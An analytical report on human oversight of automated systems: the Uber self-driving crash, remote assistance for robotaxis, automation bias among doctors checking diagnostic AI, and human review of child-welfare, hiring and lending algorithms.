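The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

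Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to let the system check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the system's limits still could not prevent a collision after that second, the system would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

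The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands if they conflicted with the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With its standard system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

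### How much time there was to brake

An operator has to notice the hazard, decide what to do and move a foot to the brake, and then the car needs room to stop. The time available for the human part is:

time to notice and act = distance / speed − speed / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the time the car would take to reach the pedestrian at a steady speed. The second allows for the braking distance.

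The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. It was travelling at about 66 feet per second (45 mph) and could brake at about 30 feet per second squared, so an attentive operator would have had roughly 2.6 seconds to notice her and start braking. The NTSB's figure is 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the whole 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at full speed. Allowing that an attentive operator might have seen Herzberg earlier, the board concluded that they would have had two to four seconds to respond.

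By the time Vasquez looked up, the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg and needed about 65 feet to stop, so even instant, full braking could only have reduced the force of the impact. When the system's pause began, an operator would have had less than a tenth of a second to start braking and still stop in time.

Vasquez's right to take over was therefore of little use by the time the system relied on it. Uber could have made it more useful by keeping her eyes on the road, warning her earlier or running the car more slowly. At 25 mph, she would have had about six seconds to respond over the same 243 feet.

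### One operator, rarely checked

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made the notes easier to enter and one-person crews let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as Cruise, used two people.

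The NTSB concluded that this change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. A second person could have spotted Herzberg and would have reminded the operator to pay attention. The operator also had to look away from the road occasionally to enter notes on the tablet.

Uber's checks on its operators were weak. A camera recorded Vasquez, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. Uber said that managers made random spot checks but conceded that these were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the rest. Because managers mostly checked operators who had been reported, these figures do not show how common phone use was.

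Vasquez had a clean disciplinary record and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, but none of these measured whether she watched the road. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg about 23 minutes later.

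### Complacency and a television programme

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the inattention that reliable systems encourage. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so an operator had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. People who approve the actions of software agents face a similar problem.

Complacency does not fully explain what Vasquez did. According to the streaming service's records, her account began playing a television programme at 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached the public road, so her attention did not simply drift after a long period of monitoring that evening. Months of uneventful trips may have made watching a programme seem safe, but the board had no direct evidence of how her habits had developed.

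The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

### Who was legally responsible

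Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road.

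Her lawyers said the programme had been playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been reading work messages on another phone on her knee. One lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

Even the defence said Vasquez was looking at a phone, so she bears some responsibility. But punishing the operator does not fix a system that warns too late, and the company's managers could have found out long before the crash whether she was watching the road.

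### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads immediately after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two hours. The old rules had allowed ten hours of driving, with a break required after four and a half. Two hours is still four times Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective monitoring.

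Uber also let any employee report a safety concern and request a suspension of testing, which is close to stop-work authority. The company kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and changed its own software to account for people crossing between intersections. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

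The NTSB said that the second operator and the attention monitoring begin to address Uber's poor oversight. It judged the changes by their purpose and did not measure whether operators looked away less often or took over sooner. Later safety figures would not have shown how much either change helped, because Uber changed almost everything at once and initially tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. Measuring that would require comparing otherwise similar cars with and without a chime or a second operator.

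### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxis usually have nobody at the wheel. When a car meets something it cannot interpret, it sends a request for help to a remote worker. In February 2026, Waymo, the leading US operator, had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Waymo wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that these workers do not continuously watch any car and that, after answering a request, they wait for the next one, which may come from a different car.

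Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to a commentary quoted by Human Progress. Contrary to the commentary's argument, Waymo's ratio doesn't prove that its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, though they may. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 workers could answer 8,400 an hour, nearly three for every car in the fleet. All seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to say how often their remote staff help, according to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

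The companies also differ in what they let remote staff do:

| Company | Powers of remote staff | Average one-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise the car; a specialist team can also move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise the car or change its path; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
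| Motional | Approve or suggest a plan; sometimes tell the car to stop safely | 300 milliseconds to the worker, 80 back |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a plan; no access to the brakes | 100 to 140 milliseconds |
| Aurora (lorries) | Advise the vehicle only | Not disclosed |

Most of these workers have less power to stop a vehicle than Vasquez had. Motional's workers can tell a car to stop, but the car's software determines how to do so safely. Tesla's staff can take direct control only once a car has stopped or almost stopped. Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car but had never used it outside training.

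Working conditions also vary by company. May Mobility gives its workers a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and blocks video streaming on their computers. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks. The companies' letters do not show whether either arrangement keeps workers more alert.

### Too slow for emergencies

Markey's office worries about connection delays, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these workers do not drive, and reading and answering a request takes much longer than sending it. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. At 45 mph, a car travels about 16 feet in 250 milliseconds but 330 feet in five seconds, which is more than the distance between the curve and Herzberg. A faster connection would hardly help in an emergency like that one.

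Waymo accepts this limit and leaves collision avoidance to the car. Its remote staff can help more once a car has stopped. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked but still hit a student, who suffered minor injuries. A remote worker then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

This arrangement spares people hours of watching an uneventful road, but it relies on the car to detect when it needs help. Uber's software misclassified Herzberg for more than four seconds without detecting an emergency. The same kind of error in a robotaxi would not trigger a request for help.

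### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote worker can give a wrong answer even when a self-driving car requests help in time. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) presents these findings as preliminary and does not explain why the worker got it wrong.

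Markey's office asked whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The NTSB said the worker was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff is an unlikely explanation. The car had stopped safely and could have waited for a second opinion. Waymo could require two workers to agree on a question like this one before the car moves.

This car followed unsafe advice, although companies say their cars reject it. The error came a month after Waymo told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The recall took place during an investigation into Waymo's cars passing school buses.

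No federal standards for remote assistance existed when Senator Markey's office published its report in March 2026. He asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was preparing legislation on workers' qualifications and location, connection delays and reporting.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A regulator can look at several incidents together and take all of a company's cars off a type of road, while a remote worker helping one car may see only a single confusing lane closure.

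Minneapolis has considered requiring a person behind the wheel of Waymo's self-driving cars. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, reports that safety was a major reason for the proposal, but protecting drivers' jobs was a bigger one. If the city wants these operators to prevent crashes, it should also require attention monitoring, regular breaks and warnings early enough for them to act.

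## Physicians who check AI diagnoses

In the largest randomised trial of doctors working with diagnostic AI, radiologists who used it found a higher share of breast cancers. In small experiments, doctors often accepted the AI's mistakes. No measure against automation bias has strong support so far.

### An AI that kept getting worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians notice when a reliable AI breaks down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors training under supervision and 11 experienced doctors.

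Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each one. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

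Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half first recorded their own answer and confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers expected this second procedure, a form of cognitive forcing, to help.

| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | Above the AI's, below that of unaided participants |
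| 21 to 30 | 50% | Above the AI's, below that of unaided participants |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58%, also below that of unaided participants |

The unaided figures come from the first answers of the group that answered before seeing the recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly from block to block, so the later sounds were not simply harder.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants' accuracy equaled their detection rate. They caught 58% of the AI's errors, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

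Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 reported it, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. A duty manager who relied on doctors to report a failing tool would have received few reports.

The participants who answered first also lost confidence in their own initial answers, even though those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with the AI doubted themselves instead of the AI. This is plausible because they had read that the AI was 96% accurate, and they were not told the right answer after each recording. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, likewise conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence against an AI's suggestions.

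Recording an answer first did not help. In the last block, participants who did so caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Some of them must have written down the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. The gap is uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 2 points in favour of cognitive forcing to 27 points against it. The experiment therefore does not support cognitive forcing, and it is only weak evidence that the procedure does harm.

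Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether oversight has worked. The first is whether the doctor and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, and the second is whether they are at least as accurate as the doctor alone. The participants failed the first test when the AI performed well and the second when it performed poorly.

The experiment was artificial in ways that could push the results in either direction. The participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, either of which would have made the AI's errors easier to catch. On the other hand, they worked in a quiet room with no patients waiting, and a real fault would probably be subtler than ten wrong answers in a row. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may also have affected the results.

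### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

An earlier experiment showed how far a wrong suggestion can mislead a specialist. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

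| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of tools in clinical use. The experiment shows that AI can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often it does so in a screening clinic.

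Following a wrong AI suggestion is a commission error. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues also studied omission errors, in which the AI fails to mark a cancer and the reader misses it too. They tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. They also spent less time looking at these images with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

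The result is based on only 60 mammograms, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). The AI missed cancers in 14 of them, a much higher proportion than a screening clinic would see.

Experience seems to protect doctors from AI errors more in some settings than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI flagged a harmless feature, the inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. But the AI misled experienced readers in the two mammography experiments, so a hospital should not assume that senior staff will catch its errors.

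In an earlier experiment led by Gaube, which Sánchez also reviews, incorrect advice impaired physicians' diagnoses about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

Doctors also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI correctly gave a high probability to every case of a severely narrowed heart valve. Five cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of these cases without the AI and only slightly fewer with it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, described by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4, an older language model, and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. A measure that only made doctors more sceptical of AI could therefore leave some patients without a correct diagnosis.

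### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence in favour of AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial whose final results are reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

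Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. In an earlier analysis of the trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

In the two years before the next screening, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers (cancers that screening had not detected) in the AI group and 93 in the other group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) calls this a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. On this measure, the trial shows that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, but does not show whether it was better.

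The raw counts also make the 80.5% harder to interpret. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

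Even so, a randomised trial of this size in a working screening programme is much stronger evidence than an experiment with ten readers. Its main limits are that it covered one country and one AI system, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a smaller Swedish experiment with a less favourable result. Radiologists read a set of old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They found 16 cancers they had missed without AI, but missed 39 they had found without it. Radiologists may read differently when they know that a set contains many cancers, so the trial is the better guide to ordinary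 screening.

### How AI can help on average and still mislead

The Swedish trial measured how well the whole screening procedure worked, not how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. Radiologists can find more cancers overall while finding fewer of those that the AI misses:

share of cancers found = (share the AI marks × share of those found) + (share the AI misses × share of those found)

Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the AI marks 85 of the cancers and misses 15. The 85 is invented, but the totals below match the Swedish trial. The middle column uses the detection rates of the readers studied by Taib and colleagues (71% and 39%).

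| | Found among the 85 marked | Found among the 15 missed | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 63 | 11 | 74 |
| Radiologists with AI | 75 | 6 | 81 |

The hospital detects seven more cancers overall, but its radiologists now catch barely half as many of the cancers the AI misses as they would have found alone. If the hospital looks only at the total, it will conclude that its human oversight is working well.

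This matters most if the AI deteriorates. In the example, radiologists using the AI find about 14 percentage points more of the cancers it marks and 32 points fewer of the cancers it misses. If those effects stayed the same, the radiologists would find more cancers without the AI once it missed more than about 30% of them. They might become more careful as the AI got worse, but the heart-sounds experiment suggests that many would not notice.

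Another weakness of the Swedish procedure is that a cancer the AI wrongly rates as low-risk gets one human reader instead of two. This arrangement saves much of the work, and the interval cancers suggest that it did little harm with this AI. A hospital that adopts it with a different system should check again whether it does harm.

A hospital can find some of the AI's errors by reviewing the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Estimates reported by ecancer suggest that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of these cancers at the previous screening. The hospital could check what the AI marked on each of those images and what the radiologist did. This method is slow because the cancers take up to two years to appear. Planted errors would give results sooner.

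### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

Doctors who get used to AI may also become worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, the doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It doesn't measure how often doctors catch the AI's errors, because nobody knows how many adenomas the patients really had.

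In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

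The comparison was not randomised, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 of the relevant colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with or without its help. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect what they find. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as would happen if an unusually good period had given way to an ordinary one.

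Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies with AI, more than on AI-free days but less than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had already come to depend on it. But anything that lowered detection in every colonoscopy, such as a different mix of patients, would produce the same pattern. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was also not statistically significant after adjustment.

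A longer study did not find a loss of skill. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises this non-randomised study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who had high detection rates at the start continued to improve when they worked without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. The study covered a longer period and more doctors than the Polish one, and is at least as informative. Loss of skill in colonoscopy is therefore a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet established that it happens. Budzyń and colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to critics.

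If the fall was real, the doctors may have been looking less carefully because they had grown used to the marks on the screen, rather than losing skill. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Reduced attention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but it would do patients the same harm on a day when the AI was unavailable.

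### Which countermeasures have support

Explanations have the most encouraging result, though from only six radiologists. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, the radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI that also highlighted the parts of the image behind its assessment. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's assessment wrong, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of cases without the highlighting and about 17% with it.

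Other explanations have made matters worse, as in the EDPS's example of clinicians choosing antidepressants. The difference may depend on how easily a doctor can check the explanation. A radiologist can look at a highlighted area and see normal tissue, whereas a sentence in favour of a drug may sound convincing without giving the doctor anything to check. Sánchez makes a similar argument about AI advice in general, but presents it as an untested hypothesis. The evidence so far supports explanations only where they direct the doctor to something visible. Such explanations may do little to reduce omission errors, since an AI that has missed a cancer may have nothing useful to highlight.

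Training in AI does not fully protect doctors from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the model's advice contained serious errors in three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Training may still help, as the EDPS believes, but completing a course does not prove to a hospital that a doctor will catch errors.

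*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a countermeasure properly, by giving it to some doctors at random and withholding it from others. The countermeasure is a nudge, a prompt or design feature meant to make doctors match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice. The 72 participants, who had also trained in AI, worked through six written cases. A trial this short cannot show whether a nudge still works after doctors have seen it every day for a year, when many would click past it.

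The heart-sounds experiment does not support cognitive forcing, but there may be other reasons to ask doctors to record their own view first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that doing so could help preserve diagnostic skill but would take extra time. The practice would also give the hospital a continuous record of how accurate its doctors are without AI and how often they give up a correct answer. An analyst could use that record to find problems the doctors had not noticed.

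There are plausible arguments for having doctors regularly work without AI, but no trial has tested it. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. The scheduled practice resembles Bainbridge's advice to give operators some hands-on control in every shift. Sánchez also favours such audits but notes that nobody knows how often they should happen or how large a decline they could reliably detect. A small department would need many months of colonoscopies to tell a real fall of six percentage points from chance.

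None of these measures would help much against a tool that fails across a whole hospital, because a doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot work out how often the tool misses cases or raises false alarms. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system from the hospital software company Epic that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

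These results strengthen the case for checking the AI's accuracy centrally instead of waiting for doctors to complain. The most promising aid for doctors reading scans is a highlighted area they can check themselves, though a larger trial should test it on the AI's misses as well as its false alarms.

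## Officials, recruiters and lenders who review algorithmic advice

The EU's AI Act relies on human reviewers, such as officials, recruiters and lenders, to protect people's rights. Child-welfare officials in Pennsylvania often made sound decisions even when a software fault gave them the wrong risk score. They could check the score against other information they had. Recruiters and lenders in a European experiment had no such information to check an AI's advice against. They did not benefit from its good advice, but its discriminatory advice still influenced them.

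### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

When somebody reports possible child neglect or abuse to the hotline in Allegheny County, a call screener decides whether a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records about everyone involved to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. One of its models predicts whether the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another predicts whether somebody will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

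Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history of contact with child welfare could appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners did. Giving screeners wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical, so the fault offered a rare test on real cases. The researchers excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports in which the screener had a choice.

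| Cases | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Tool showed 11 to 15, but the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Tool showed 11 to 15, and the score was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Tool showed the "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Tool showed the "mandatory" label by mistake | 57% |

The screeners investigated underrated cases about twice as often as other cases with similar scores. If they had simply followed the score, the first two rows would match. Cases that deserved the "mandatory" label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the tool showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

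The screeners were worse at spotting exaggerated risks. They rejected mistaken "mandatory" labels more often than correct ones. The gap is wider than the nine points in the table because the 66% includes the mistaken labels. But they still investigated more than half of the mislabelled cases. Some of those investigations were probably justified, since a family with a correct score of 17 may well need a visit. Below the highest scores, the screeners showed no clear tendency to discount exaggerated scores, which can lead to unnecessary investigations of families.

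The social workers' later decisions suggest that the screeners had picked out the right families. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underrated ones and 15% of the rest. Nobody knows what the social workers would have found in the cases that the screeners closed.

The study also measures only how well the screeners corrected for a software fault. It does not show how often they caught scores that were calculated properly but still wrong about a family.

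### What the screeners knew

The screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's records in the county's data system, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the information and the experience helped, but they could not test either explanation because every screener had the same access and the study looked back at decisions already made. They also wonder whether screeners who started after the tool arrived would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators.

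The tool showed only a score, without an explanation or the data behind it. This may have encouraged screeners to open the records themselves. A neat summary of the family's history would have contained the same false zeros, and screeners might have trusted it.

After the tool's introduction, screeners still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. Among cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence among several. The researchers found no sign of racial differences in screeners' willingness to follow the tool that would have widened existing disparities.

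A screener who read the file and formed a view of the family would often have reached the right decision without noticing that the score was wrong. The screeners apparently didn't discover the fault itself, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the tool had displayed its inputs. An analyst could have found it sooner by checking whether the low-scoring families that screeners kept sending for investigation had anything in common.

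The result still supports human review. If the county had acted on the score alone, the fault would have left some high-risk children without a visit. The screeners prevented some of that harm, even though overriding the "mandatory" label took extra effort.

### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 points, turned it into 300 and decided how much to give back.

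The researchers used the results to train a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality and a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from every pair. The researchers randomly assigned 474 of them to get advice from the fair AI, 477 to get advice from the generic AI and 460 to decide alone. Participants earned more if the person they had chosen solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

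The professionals knew what kind of AI they had. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many plus or minus signs the AI had given each applicant for being male or female.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the centre's full report, compare the applicants whom participants chose with those the AI recommended:

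| Task and advice | Average result of chosen applicants | Average result of recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 correct sums | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

With or without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The table may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers trained it on these same applicants and set none aside for testing. But the professionals did not defer to it, and the researchers describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

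The generic AI still affected who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair AI. Participants chose Italians less often with the generic AI than without it. In the full report, the generic AI reduced the preference for women across all participants, and turned it into discrimination against women only among male participants. The conference paper describes this reversal without limiting it to men.

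People who mostly ignore an AI can still absorb its bias. A recommendation that changes one choice in 20 does little for average performance, but if those changes mostly go against Italians, fewer Italians get loans. A bank that looked only at how often its staff overrode the AI would find that they often decided for themselves, and could miss the discrimination.

The fair AI did not make the decisions fair either. Participants followed it no more often than the generic AI, and German participants were still biased against Italians when they used it. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it, so the fair AI at least did not help them discriminate more precisely.

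Asking participants how they had used the advice would not have helped either, so a quality analyst needs records of actual decisions. Participants who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it, and those given the fair AI rated it no fairer than the others rated the generic one.

### What the company wants

The evidence about company norms comes from interviews with 13 of the experiment's participants, seven of whom also joined group workshops. The experiment itself did not vary these norms. The interviewees generally saw themselves as representing their employer, and some would accept discriminatory advice if it fitted the company's strategy. One finance professional said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination.

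Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these views are. But the experiment's incentives were consistent with them, since participants earned money for choosing applicants who performed well and nothing for treating applicants equally. Warning people that an AI may discriminate is different from telling them to correct the discrimination. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

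The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends guidance and feedback, along with continuous monitoring of the decisions that people and AI make together. This is sensible, although the study did not test whether guidance or feedback would have changed the results.

### Spain's domestic violence scores

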